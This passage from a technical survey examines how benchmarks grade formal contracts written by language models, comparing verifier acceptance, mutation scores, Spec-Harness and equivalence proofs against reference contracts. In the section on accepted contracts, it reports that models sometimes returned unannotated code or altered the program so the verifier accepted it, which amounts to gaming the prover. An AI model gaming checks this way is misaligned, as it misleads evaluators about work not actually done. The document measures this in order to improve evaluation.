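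Wang and colleagues test the contract without the program. They use Verus to try to prove that the precondition is equivalent to false and, separately, that the postcondition is equivalent to true. Either proof shows that the contract is vacuous, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the contract is sound. The test also catches only these extreme cases. If a square root function's postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, the contract still passes because it rules out negative results.

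### FormalBench and the undecided contracts

FormalBench, the 2025 benchmark that Le-Cong and colleagues built from 700 hand-checked Java programs, based its grading on whether OpenJML could prove that a program met its generated contract. Each model received a program and wrote a JML contract for it, plus the loop annotations that OpenJML needs. Without examples in the prompt, the better models succeeded on about 10% of the programs (11.2% for GPT-4o, 10.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.4% for DeepSeek-V3). The best prompt with worked examples raised DeepSeek-V3's rate to 16.6%, and letting models repair their answers using the error messages brought the best rate to about 20%.

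These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2026, coding agents that could make repeated calls to OpenJML got 68% to 87% of a 120-program sample accepted, though with overflow checks switched off.

A low acceptance rate doesn't mean that the rejected contracts were wrong. The most common failure was a syntax error, and about a quarter of the answers to prompts without examples were invalid, for example because they contained ordinary comments instead of JML. Other contracts used notation that the prover cannot handle. For a method that counts the 1-bits in all the integers up to n, one contract stated that the result is the sum of the bit counts from 1 to n. This is accurate, but OpenJML doesn't support reasoning about such sums, so the rejection is a false fail.

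A failed postcondition doesn't always mean that the contract is wrong. OpenJML reports that the prover "cannot establish" the assertion. The cause may be a false postcondition, a missing precondition or a loop annotation that lacks detail, and only the first two are faults in the contract.

Le-Cong and colleagues separated failures from "unknown" results, which earlier evaluations had often merged. For GPT-4o without examples, 56.4% of the contracts failed and 11.2% succeeded, so nearly a third were undecided. Most of these lacked some detail the proof needed, and few timed out. When the researchers inspected undecided contracts, they found them generally better than the failed ones, so a grader that treats the two alike penalises some of the better contracts.

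### Counting the mutants that fail to verify

To measure how tightly an accepted contract constrains the program, Le-Cong and colleagues made mutants of each program and tried to verify every mutant against the same contract:

```
completeness rate = mutants that the verifier does not accept
                    / all mutants of the program
```

If a contract fully specifies the program's behaviour, the verifier should fail to prove it for any mutant that behaves differently. Unlike the mutant-based grading in the previous section, this requires no test inputs, because the verifier checks all inputs at once.

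To compare the rate with human judgement, annotators labelled 20 model-written contracts, 8 as complete and 12 as incomplete. They then chose the more complete contract in each of the 66 possible pairs among the 12. The average rate was 0.91 for the complete contracts and 0.77 for the incomplete ones. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the rate and the annotators was 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but the sample is small, and 0.77 is a high average for contracts that people considered incomplete.

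The completeness rate is also defined only for contracts that already verify, so CodeLlama-34B could score 100% on completeness with a success rate of 0.1%, or one program out of 700.

A mutant that verifies doesn't always indicate a weak contract, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. Le-Cong and colleagues filtered these out with a separate tool, and found only 3 equivalent mutants among the 232 they then inspected. But equivalent mutants always survive, so they make up a much larger share of the survivors. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) inspected 284 surviving mutants of Dafny programs, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 pointed to weaknesses, and 50 were inconclusive. The 77 led them to five weak contracts. One of these, for finding the common elements of two arrays, had the flaw described earlier that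 an empty list always satisfies it. The program still verified without the block that adds elements to the result.

Silva and colleagues test whether surviving mutants are equivalent to the original program by running them. Their tool looks for a mutant that verifies and an input on which its output differs from the original's. Finding both proves that the contract allows more than one output for the same input. One contract, which its benchmark had labelled strong, is for a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The contract requires only that the answer is not negative. The tool replaced the entire method with one that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462.

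Silva and colleagues call a contract weak if it allows several outputs, but that isn't always a fault. A faithful contract for the two-sum task, for example, accepts both [1, 2] and [2, 1]. When a task has only one right answer, though, their evidence is conclusive, unlike a mutation score. For 324 methods, the tool produced a score but no proof either way, and the researchers later settled these cases by other means. Of the 72 contracts that turned out to allow exactly one output, 61 had scored below 100% because equivalent mutants survived. Another 21 contracts scored 100% but were weak.

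Mutants that fail to verify are just as hard to interpret. A mutant may fail because the contract forbids what it does, because an annotation no longer fits the changed loop, or because the verifier ran out of time. The completeness rate counts all three as detections. Amaral and colleagues exclude timeouts from their score as inconclusive.

### A contract that is wrong in two directions

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, show how little the rate can reveal about a particular contract. (An earlier version of the paper was called VeriAct.) Their example is changeCase, a Java method that turns a lowercase letter into the matching capital, turns a capital into the matching lowercase letter, and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it, here in plain notation:

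```
requires  'A' <= c <= 'z'
ensures   if 'a' <= c <= 'z', then 'A' <= result <= 'Z'
```

OpenJML accepts the contract, but its postcondition is too weak and its precondition is too strong. The postcondition allows 'Q' as the result for 'b' and any character as the result for 'B'. The precondition excludes characters such as '+' and '~', which the method handles correctly.

Misu and colleagues computed the completeness rate for several versions of this contract, using 33 mutants. The counts below follow from the published rates.

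| Contract for changeCase | Mutants that fail to verify | Completeness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (`ensures true`) | 3 | 0.09 |
| As the model wrote it | 12 | 0.36 |
| The same, without the precondition | 13 | 0.39 |
| Exact postcondition for every branch | 31 | 0.94 |

The order is right, but removing the faulty precondition fixes one of the two errors and hardly changes the score, because the postcondition constrains the result only for lowercase letters. For example, a mutant that returns a space for '+' survives under the original contract because the precondition excludes '+'. Removing the precondition makes '+' a legal input, but the mutant still survives because the postcondition doesn't cover '+'. It would fail only if the postcondition were repaired too.

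The one additional failure occurred because OpenJML could not prove a range check in the mutated code, which has nothing to do with the contract. The same problem gives the empty contract its score of 0.09. Even the exact contract cannot reach 1.0, because two of the mutants behave exactly like the original program. If someone strengthened the postcondition incorrectly, the contract would no longer verify and would have no completeness rate.

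### Four scores from a method without a body

Misu and colleagues designed Spec-Harness to locate the error, partly so that coding agents could use the scores as feedback. It grades each clause separately, in each direction. To do this, it replaces the method's body with a stub, a few lines that set the inputs and the output to particular values. For changeCase, one stub might set c to 'b' and the result to 'B'. OpenJML then tries to prove that these values satisfy the contract and, separately, that they violate it.

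Whichever proof succeeds decides the case. If neither succeeds within 300 seconds, Spec-Harness leaves the case out of the score. In the completeness rate, by contrast, the absence of a proof counts as a detection. Stubs are also much easier to verify than whole methods because they contain no loops and so need no loop annotations.

| Score | Values fixed in the stub | What OpenJML must prove | Error behind a low score |
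|---|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | A valid input and the program's output | The contract accepts them | Postcondition too strong |
| PostComp | A valid input and an altered output | The contract rejects them | Postcondition too weak |
| PreCorr | A valid input | The precondition accepts it | Precondition too strong |
| PreComp | An input on which the program fails | The precondition rejects it | Precondition too weak |

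For changeCase, a stub with input 'b' and the wrong output 'C' satisfies the contract, which lowers PostComp. A stub with the input '+' violates the precondition, which lowers PreCorr. Excluding '+' also affects PostComp, because a contract does not constrain outputs for inputs that its precondition excludes, so it cannot reject a wrong output for '+'. No character makes changeCase fail, so the method has no PreComp score.

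Each score is the share of decided cases that gave the desired result. Misu and colleagues generated the test inputs automatically, using boundary values, a standard test generator and a search for inputs that expose new mutants. They then ran the original program on each input to label it. If the program returned normally, they counted the input as valid and the output as correct. If it crashed or ran out of time, the input became a candidate for the invalid set. They scored each contract on five valid inputs, with up to five altered outputs for each, such as the correct answer plus or minus 1.

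Five inputs were enough to reach about 98% of the branches in the programs. On a sample of 360 contracts, using twelve inputs instead of five changed the share that reached a given score by about 2 percentage points on average and 5.6 at most. Misu and colleagues therefore disregard differences of up to about six points.

### What the accepted contracts contained

The Spec-Harness evaluation used contracts that OpenJML had already accepted. The contracts came from three prompting methods, each used with six language models, and from two older tools that don't use language models. The programs were 120 methods from one benchmark and 662 from FormalBench, with class and method names replaced to avoid revealing their purpose.

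Of the 14,936 accepted specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. In 1,888 of these, the model had returned the program with no contract at all, so OpenJML had nothing to check it against. In another 840 (5.6%), the model had changed the code, usually in the method body, so the proof was about a different program. Wang and colleagues cite LiveFMBench as further evidence that gaming the prover inflates measured accuracy.

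The share with no postcondition depends heavily on the prompting method. It was about a third for two methods but only 2.6% for the FormalBench prompts. In the worst case, one combination of method and model had a 38.5% acceptance rate on FormalBench, and all 255 accepted outputs were unannotated programs.

Misu and colleagues gave a zero to every specification that had no postcondition or changed the code. To count as adequate, a specification had to score at least 0.75 on both PostCorr and PostComp, meaning that it held on most valid executions and rejected most wrong outputs. Only 35.6% did. Many of the others were true but weak, as 65.2% reached the threshold on PostCorr and 40.1% on PostComp. Of the specifications that did not automatically get a zero, about 48% were adequate. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap for Verus, where 42.3% of accepted files passed three further checks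 without a flag.

The threshold is lenient. A contract can reach it while wrongly rejecting one valid output in five, and it can have a faulty precondition. So 35.6% is not an estimate of the share of contracts that were faithful, which could well be lower.

The gap was largest for Houdini, one of the older tools, which starts with a large set of candidate clauses and removes those the verifier can refute. It had the highest acceptance rates, 94.2% on the smaller benchmark and 66.9% on FormalBench, but it produced adequate specifications for only 2% and 0% of the tasks. The cause was its preconditions. A verifier assumes preconditions and doesn't try to refute them, so Houdini kept them all, including ones that contradicted each other. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. These specifications still did fairly well on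 PreComp, because a precondition that rejects every input also rejects the invalid ones.

### How far to trust the four scores

Two doctoral students with long experience of Java rated 100 of the accepted specifications without seeing the scores. Their verdict on overall adequacy matched the 0.75 rule for 67 of them. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, which the rule accounts for only indirectly. The two precondition scores, taken separately, matched the raters' judgments more closely, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.70.

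The completeness rate was defined for only 55 of the 100 specifications, because the rest did not verify under FormalBench's stricter settings. On those 55, it correlated surprisingly well with the human completeness ratings, at 0.72 compared with 0.45 for PostComp. Yet only 27% of the detections came from a postcondition that rejected a mutant, while 32% came from timeouts and 40% from other verification failures in the mutated code. Perhaps a detailed contract gives the prover more to establish about each mutant, and so more chances to fail. The rate seems adequate for ranking contracts, but Spec-Harness is more useful for repairing one.

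Spec-Harness runs OpenJML with settings that ignore overflow and rounding, and its stubs cannot represent a method that modifies an array in place. Misu and colleagues say that both limitations make scores too low.

A more basic problem is that Spec-Harness takes its labels from the program. It counts an altered output as wrong even if the task allows it, as with [2, 1] in the two-sum task. Its input labels can also be misleading. A binary search given the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] and k = 2 returns a result without crashing, so Spec-Harness would label the input valid and penalise a contract that requires a sorted array, even though the task requires one. FormalBench's programs match their descriptions, but even a program that behaves correctly on every legal input doesn't show which inputs are legal.

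## Proving that a generated contract matches a reference contract

Some benchmarks supply a reference contract for each task, so a grader can try to prove that the generated contract allows exactly the same inputs and outputs. This is the strongest static check in use. Like verifier acceptance, it covers every input, but it can also show whether the precondition or postcondition is too strong or too weak, if the reference is right.

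### Four implications

Wang and colleagues split the comparison into four implications and have Verus try to prove each one separately. In the table, P and Q are the generated precondition and postcondition, and P0 and Q0 are those of the reference. For example, P0 ⇒ P means that P admits every input that P0 admits. The last column shows which of the wrong search contracts would fail if the right one were the reference.

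| Implication | Error that a failed proof suggests | Search contract that fails |
|---|---|---|
| P0 ⇒ P | Precondition too strong | "Distinct values" |
| Q ⇒ Q0 | Postcondition too weak | "Any match", "found only" |
| P ⇒ P0 | Precondition too weak | "Length only" |
| Q0 ⇒ Q | Postcondition too strong | "Found only" |

"Found only" appears twice because, besides rejecting −1, it accepts any position that holds k when only the leftmost is right.

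If all four proofs succeed, the contracts are equivalent. For some purposes the first two, P0 ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q0, are enough. By Hoare's rule of consequence, they guarantee that every program satisfying the generated contract also satisfies the reference. The other two test whether the generated contract demands more than the reference.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with min_sublist, a function that returns a shortest list from a nonempty collection S. A generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to be a member of S. For S = {[1, 2], [3]}, the right answer is [3], but the contract also allows [9], which has the right length but isn't in S. The program still verifies because [3] satisfies the contract too. Comparing the contract with the reference exposes the error, because [9] satisfies Q but not Q0, so no proof of Q ⇒ Q0 can exist. The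 other three implications hold, so the fault is a postcondition that is too weak.

### Inputs that the precondition excludes

A failed proof doesn't always mean that the contracts differ, since a prover can fail to prove a true implication. Even with a perfect prover, equivalent contracts can fail this check, because the four implications compare the postconditions on all inputs, including those that the precondition excludes.

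The correct search contract requires arr[i] ≠ k for every position i before pos. A contract that requires arr[i] < k instead is just as good, because in a sorted array all elements before the leftmost k are smaller than k. The two versions therefore agree on every valid input. They disagree on the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] with k = 2 and pos = 1, where 3 ≠ 2 is true and 3 < 2 is false. The precondition excludes this array, but if Q0 ⇒ Q has to hold for every array, the implication is false and the faithful contract's postcondition appears too strong.

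A restricted comparison avoids this:

```
for every input and output:
    if P0 and P both hold for the input, then Q implies Q0
```

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this form is more precise. They keep the unrestricted one because it ties each failure to a single clause, whereas the restricted form mixes the precondition into the comparison of postconditions and makes the direction of an error harder to identify. This mixing is a real drawback, because if P admits no input, the restricted implication holds for any Q, so a bad precondition can hide a bad postcondition. Comparing postconditions on all inputs that satisfy P0, whether or not they satisfy P, would avoid both problems, because the result would no longer depend on the generated precondition. It would also match the definition of faithfulness, which ignores the postcondition on illegitimate inputs.

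*SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates verified Dafny programs, also uses the unrestricted form, comparing postconditions without assuming the precondition. It does assume the precondition in a separate check that the generated and reference programs return the same output.

### CLEVER's hidden references

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made the equivalence proof part of the task. The benchmark uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Dafny and Verus search for most of a proof automatically, but in Lean the model has to write the proof, and Lean checks every step.

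The benchmark adapts 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The model reads a description and writes a specification without seeing the reference, then has to prove that its specification is equivalent to the reference. In a second stage, it writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference, so a bad specification in the first stage doesn't affect the second.

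Thakur and colleagues wrote the references as logical statements that Lean cannot run, to stop models from copying the program out of the specification. For a function that adds two integers, the reference requires result − x − y = 0. One model wrote result = x + y, and a few lines of algebra proved the two statements equivalent.

That addition problem was the only one that any tested model completed from end to end in 2025, with 600 seconds per problem. No configuration proved more than three specifications equivalent to their references. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, object that such sparse results barely distinguish the models and don't show whether a failure came from the specification or the proof. Ye and colleagues add a more practical objection, that a developer who already has a correct reference has little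 reason to generate another contract. A benchmark can still use the method to measure how well a model writes contracts, but grading a contract for a new task requires someone to write a reference first.

The scores rose quickly. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the same problems to three coding agents that could call Lean repeatedly and had an hour or more per attempt.

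| System | Specifications proved equivalent, of 161 | Completed end to end, of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46 | 35 |

The counts combine several runs, and Claude had one more run than the others. The longer time limit also accounts for some of the improvement over 2025.

Difficulty finding a proof rarely stopped the agents. In Claude's first run, 59 proofs succeeded and four attempts timed out. For 66 of the remaining problems, the agent argued that the reference was wrong, and for 22 it argued that the two specifications were different but defensible readings of the description. It argued that its own specification was wrong in nine cases and that both were wrong in one.

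This weakens a common objection to equivalence proofs. In an earlier study, Yang and colleagues compared human and model specifications for 29 HumanEval problems, written for Rocq, another proof assistant. Both specifications for each problem had passed every test. Their prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved both directions of the equivalence for nine pairs, one direction for three and neither for 17. Inspection showed that the three one-directional pairs were also equivalent, and Yang and colleagues concluded that equivalence proofs systematically underestimate quality. They don't report inspecting the other 17, so some of those may not be equivalent. The agents in the later study usually supplied a concrete counterexample when they called a reference wrong, which is much more informative than a failed proof attempt.

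### Errors in half of the references

Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 references, even though annotators had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each one and another 15 minutes reviewing it. Sosso's team sent every finding to Thakur and colleagues, who accepted them all. An earlier study that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18 problems.

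Difficulties with Lean's notation account for 48 of the flawed references. The most common mistake, in 15 of them, was to write "A and B" where the task needed "if A, then B". For the search task, this mistake would require that the array is sorted and pos is right, instead of requiring that pos is right if the array is sorted. No program can satisfy the first version, because it is false for every unsorted array, whatever the program returns. Missing parentheses caused errors in another 12 references, one of which accepts a program that always returns −1.

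In 21 cases the reference misstates the task. One specifies the smallest prime instead of the largest, and another describes decrypting a message instead of encrypting it. Proving programs correct often fails to reveal such errors. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references, more often when the flaw made the reference weaker.

For 13 more problems, the reference is sound but the description allows another reading. In two of them, the reference accepts the elements of a list in any order, while the generated specifications require the original order. In another, the function must return a root of a polynomial as a rational number, but some of the polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no rational root. The reference therefore accepts an approximation. The description doesn't mention approximation, and every generated specification requires an exact root.

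Better instructions didn't close this gap. Given guidelines for writing specifications, Claude produced 157 that the agent judged to be valid readings, up from 147, but the number proved equivalent fell from 59 to 56. Sosso and colleagues then asked for several readings of each unmatched problem, and Claude wrote 290 candidates, only 15 of which matched a reference. Across all three runs, Claude produced a valid specification for 78 of the 80 problems with sound references, but matched the reference for only 65. If those judgements of validity are right, an equivalence test against a single sound reference wrongly fails valid specifications on about one problem in six. The agents made the judgements themselves, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's and found them reliable.

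Flawed references also led to false passes. Agents proved seven generated specifications equivalent to a flawed reference or to one that relied on a flawed helper function. Three of the specifications contained the same mistake as the reference, and two others reused the flawed helper function. In one of the three, GPT-5.4 and the reference both wrongly accepted digits as keys in a task about upper and lower case. The agent noticed this error in a later run, when it saw the task's example tests.

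The last two passes come from the form of CLEVER's equivalence theorem. For two specifications A and B, it reads:

```
for every program f:
    f satisfies A on every input   if and only if   f satisfies B on every input
```

Unlike the four implications, this form ignores inputs that the precondition excludes, provided each specification includes its precondition as an "if". The versions of the search contract with ≠ and < are then equivalent. But the theorem also holds for any two specifications that no program can satisfy, because both sides are then false for every f. "Found only" would count as equivalent to a contract that requires pos to be 7 and 8 at once. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each of them.

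### Comparing the contract with the generated program

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) does not use reference contracts. Its benchmark has 2,389 problems, mostly from LeetCode. A model writes both a Dafny program and a contract, and Dafny has to prove that the two are equivalent. This means proving that the program satisfies the contract, as in ordinary verification, and also that the contract allows only what the program does.

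Their example is a function Max that returns the larger of two integers, with a postcondition that requires only max ≥ a. In plain notation, the second proof is:

```
max := any integer
assume max >= a
value := Max(a, b)
assert value == max
```

For a = 3 and b = 5, the program returns 5, but the contract also allows 3. The assertion is therefore false, and the contract gets no equivalence score.

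Like Verus, Dafny uses only a method's contract when it checks a call to that method. The script therefore has to prove that any two outputs satisfying the contract for the same input are equal. This works for Max but gives a false fail whenever a task has several right answers, as two-sum does.

The score doesn't depend on the task either. A program that always returns 0 is equivalent to the contract "the result is 0", whatever the user asked for. A contract whose precondition rules out every input would also pass both proofs. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a language model translates the contract back into English so that the user can confirm it. In their experiments, another model, Claude 4, compared the translation with the original request in place of the user.

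The second step was necessary. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score on a set of newly created problems, 2.65% with four attempts per problem, but many of its equivalent pairs contained a simplified program that didn't do what the problem asked. Claude 4 Sonnet passed both steps on 75.81% of an older set of simple programs, CloverBench, but on none of the new problems. These results date from 2025 and are probably a poor guide to current models, given how far the CLEVER scores rose in the following year.

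Zeng and colleagues also computed the equivalence score for the programs and contracts in three existing Dafny benchmarks. It was 76.22% for DafnySynthesis, 61.29% for CloverBench and 43.09% for DafnyBench, which they interpret as a serious quality problem. Some of the failures certainly reflect real defects. Among 50 expert-written examples from DafnySynthesis, they count 14 with a defective contract or program, five of which an earlier review had found. One contract omitted the requirement that an array keep its length. They could repair only eight of the 14. But failures can also come from contracts that rightly allow several outputs, or from true statements that Dafny could not prove, so the scores do not measure how common defects are.

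### Who checks the reference?

A proof that a generated contract is equivalent to a satisfiable reference shows that the two agree on every input, including those a test suite would miss. It doesn't show that either contract matches the task. If the reference omits a requirement, reflects a misreading of the description, or contains a notation error, an equivalent contract has the same fault.

Wang and colleagues looked for such faults in their 762 reference contracts, which came from five existing collections. They reviewed only suspicious references, which they selected automatically, partly by testing whether the reference or an accepted contract for the same task was vacuous. To catch disagreements shared by several models, they also selected any reference for which at least six generated contracts had passed the verifier and at least 80% of these, from three or more models, guaranteed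 more than the reference did.

This last signal is based on the fact that a verified program does provide the extra guarantee. A reviewer has to decide whether the reference omits something the task requires or the models have all described a detail of the program that the task leaves open.

The screening selected 61 of the 762 references for review, and 36 of those 61 had candidate defects. Twenty lacked a guarantee, seven contained an incorrect condition, six were vacuous, and three concerned a property that a Verus contract cannot express. Because the screening targeted suspicious cases and nobody reviewed the other 701 references, neither 36 out of 61 nor 36 out of 762 is an estimate of the overall defect rate. The defects are only candidates because the reviewers compared each reference with its program, not with the original task.

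One of the 36 was the reference for min_array, which returns the smallest value in an array. The reference didn't require the result to be an element of the array, so a number below every element, such as 1 for [4, 6], could pass as the minimum. According to a comment in the file, this requirement was lost in translation from Dafny. Eleven accepted contracts from five models included it, and all of them failed only Q0 ⇒ Q, as if their postconditions were too strong.

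Wang and colleagues added the missing guarantee to the reference, along with the loop annotations needed to prove it, and the unchanged program still verified. All 11 contracts had originally failed because of the reference, and ten were now provably equivalent to the repaired version. The last one still failed Q ⇒ Q0, but only because the grader's comparison of postconditions included the empty array, which the precondition excludes. This single repair doesn't show how often others would succeed.

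Newer benchmarks build some of this checking into their design. *Vero* (2026), which covers whole software repositories, accepts machine-checked proofs of errors in the benchmark. An agent can prove that the reference program violates its contracts, that no program can satisfy a contract, or that a set of contracts is inconsistent. Such proofs would expose the CLEVER references that no program can satisfy, but not the min_array reference, because a correct program satisfies it.

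To find weak references, *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark based on real software issues, changes one operator at a time in the reference program and requires most of the resulting mutants to fail verification. It also compares a version of the reference program with the repository's repaired code on at least 100,000 generated inputs, and has language models search for inputs on which the specification and that code disagree. These checks tie the specification closely to the repaired code, so a bug in the repair is likely to be in the reference too.

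## Using a verifier to check single test cases

A grader with labelled test cases doesn't need a reference contract, but many formal contracts can't be executed. For these, the grader can substitute one concrete case into the contract and use a verifier to look for a proof that the contract accepts the case or, in some methods, rejects it.

### Contracts that a computer cannot run

Specification languages let people write conditions that no program can check by trying values. A postcondition for the greatest common divisor of a and b might require that every integer dividing both numbers is at most the result. A loop can't try every integer, but a proof can be short. For a = 4, b = 6 and the result 2, it is enough to show that no integer larger than 4 divides 4, and that neither 3 nor 4 divides both 4 and 6.

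Ghost variables raise a different problem because they exist only for the proof, for example to record every value that a queue has held. The compiler removes them, so a running program cannot read them. Endres and colleagues run each postcondition as an assertion. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) gives quantifiers and ghost variables as the reason that this method does not carry over to languages such as Dafny and Verus.

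Rocq also has inductive predicates, which define a relation through a set of rules. Its library defines rearrangements of a list this way. The empty list is a rearrangement of itself, putting the same element at the front of both lists preserves the relation, swapping the first two elements gives a rearrangement, and a rearrangement of a rearrangement is one too. To show that [3, 1, 2] is a rearrangement of [1, 2, 3], someone has to find a chain of these rules. The same sort of condition can also be written as a recursive function, which Rocq computes. Yang and colleagues point out that one contract can mix the two styles, so it may be executable only in part.

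### One case at a time in Dafny

Lahiri keeps the contract and replaces the function's body with lines that set the inputs and the output to fixed values, a device that Spec-Harness later used too. His example is the task of finding the common elements of two arrays, with the model-written contract that an empty list always satisfies. In plain notation, the first check is:

```
a      := [3, 4, 5, 6]
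b      := [5, 7, 4, 10]
result := [4, 5]
assert every element of result occurs in both a and b
assert no element of result occurs twice
```

Dafny proves both assertions, so the contract accepts this valid case. Lahiri then alters the output. With [6] the proof fails, because 6 is not in b. With [4] or [5] it succeeds, although each list leaves out a common element. The two scores are:

```
correct        if, for every test with input i and right output o,
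               {true} x := i; y := o {Q(x, y)} holds

completeness = altered outputs for which the proof of Q fails
               / all altered outputs tried
```

The common-elements contract is correct and has a completeness of 0.6. It would have failed outright in a comparison with a reference contract, as would a vacuous contract. The method uses "true" in place of a precondition, so it grades only postconditions.

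Lahiri tried up to five altered outputs for each test. For arrays, he dropped an element or inserted a random one, but never changed the order. If he had reordered the output in the example, he would have counted [5, 4] as wrong, although it is also a right answer.

The completeness score counts a failed proof as a rejection. Lahiri acknowledges that a failed proof normally means "unknown", since a verifier can fail to prove true statements. But he alters an output only after Dafny has proved the contract correct on all the original tests. The new statement differs from a proved one in a single value, so he conjectures that much the same reasoning would prove it if it were true.

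The results fit this conjecture. Lahiri used a Dafny dataset that labels each contract as wrong, weak or strong. With a few exceptions, the strong contracts scored above 0.66 and the weak ones scored below it. Several exceptions were labelling errors. For example, one contract labelled strong was for a function that returns the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so it would accept 1,000 for [1, 2]. In three other tasks, a contract labelled strong failed the correctness check because the test was wrong, as in one test that gave 25 as the cube of 5.

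Lahiri's script could check only 64 of the dataset's 153 contracts, largely because of crude parsing of the Dafny files but partly because of the verifier. Dafny unfolds a recursive function only a few times, which is enough for a proof by induction. To count the true values in a concrete array, it would have to unfold the function once per element. To confirm that 97 is prime, it would have to check every possible divisor up to 96. Even the common-elements example needed extra assertions stating the value of each array element before Dafny could prove it. A short loop would do any of these checks almost instantly, so a grader that uses only a verifier fails to reach a verdict on some easy cases.

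### Tests as a fallback in VERINA

VERINA, Ye and colleagues' benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, has reference contracts, but it can replace the general comparison with test cases. For example, the implication P0 ⇒ P fails if the generated precondition P is stronger than the reference P0. The implication holds automatically on illegitimate inputs, because P0 is false there, so only a legitimate input that P rejects can refute it. The same argument reduces each of the other implications to one group of test cases.

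For example, suppose the task is to remove the element at index k from an array of five elements. A precondition that requires k to be less than the size minus one is wrong because it rejects the valid input k = 4. One that allows k to be as large as the size is wrong because it accepts the invalid input k = 5.

Ye and colleagues assume the reference precondition when they compare postconditions, which avoids the false fails that Wang and colleagues' comparison produces on excluded inputs. They do not assume the generated precondition, so a bad one cannot hide a bad postcondition.

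Lean can decide the resulting statement for many concrete cases. When it can't, a testing tool tries values for any variables still under a quantifier. The tool can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. Ye and colleagues run the procedure on each statement and on its negation, and keep the more conclusive result. If both attempts are inconclusive, they count the result as a failure for the lower end of the reported score range and as a pass for the upper end. The width of the range shows how much of the score depends on unknown results.

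The first version of VERINA, from 2025, relied on tests alone. Ye and colleagues considered language models too weak at proving to use them for this, and the best model they tested proved only 3.6% of the benchmark's programs correct in one attempt. In the later version, language models first try to prove each implication for all inputs, and the benchmark falls back on tests only if that fails. The top score for complete contracts hardly changed, from 51.0% for o4-mini in the first version to 52.3% in the later one for o3, a newly added model.

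Chen and colleagues classify VERINA as static verification, but every grade in the first version came from tests, and some in the second still do. A pass in the second version can therefore mean either a proof for all inputs or agreement on a small test suite. The median task has five valid cases and 12 invalid ones.

### Coins and the strength of the prover

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Coins, on proofs about single test cases. The name comes from "Coq-based instantiated specification evaluation" (Coq is the old name of Rocq). The benchmark covers all 164 HumanEval problems. For each problem, a model receives the description and a correct Python program, and writes a contract in Rocq. A second model, the prover, then writes a Rocq proof for each test case, with up to three attempts and the error messages from earlier ones. Rocq checks every proof, so it never accepts a proof of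 a false statement.

A contract must first compile. The prover must then show that it accepts the first valid case and then all the others, about 756 per problem. Finally, the prover tries to prove that the contract accepts one of ten invalid cases, which are wrong outputs of mutants. A contract that passes the earlier steps is accepted if the prover does not find such a proof.

If a proof fails on a valid case, either the contract or the prover may be at fault. Yang and colleagues call this "evaluation duality", because measuring either one requires a good version of the other. They tried to rule out faulty contracts by having experts write and review one for every problem. Six models then attempted the proofs. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved the first valid case for 124 of the 164 contracts, but all the valid cases for only 50, or 30.49%. Claude 4.5 Opus came second with 32, and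 DeepSeek-V3.1 completed none.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview then served as the prover for the contracts of all six models. The table gives the number of contracts that reached each stage, out of 164.

| Who wrote the contracts | Compile | Accept the first valid case | Accept all valid cases | Also pass the invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 124 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 |
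| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The top score was 46, or 28.05%, only four below the experts' score. Among contracts that compiled, Gemini's passed slightly more often than the experts' (36% against 30%), though its contracts may have compiled on easier problems. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how many contracts are faithful.

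Requiring a proof for every case makes the problem worse. If failures were independent, a prover that succeeded on 99.9% of true statements would complete all 756 proofs for only 47% of faithful contracts. Failures are not independent, since the prover reuses its first proof as a template, but the example shows that a small failure rate per proof can make many faithful contracts fail.

The experts' 30.49% is not a strict upper limit either. On 30 problems, at least one model's contract passed when the expert's did not. Some expert contracts may be wrong, since Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in half of CLEVER's references for nearly the same problems. Others may be correct but hard to prove things about. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the expert contracts without recursive functions, the proofs became much harder and the success rate dropped, so they consider CLEVER's ban on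 executable references too strict for a benchmark that grades contracts. The drop also means that two equally faithful contracts can get different grades because of their style.

The choice of prover affects the scores. GPT-5 proved the valid cases for only 12 of its own contracts, while Gemini proved them for 25 of the same set. Gemini also missed at least nine provable cases, since Claude 4.5 Opus proved the first case for 83 of its own contracts and Gemini did so for only 74 of that set.

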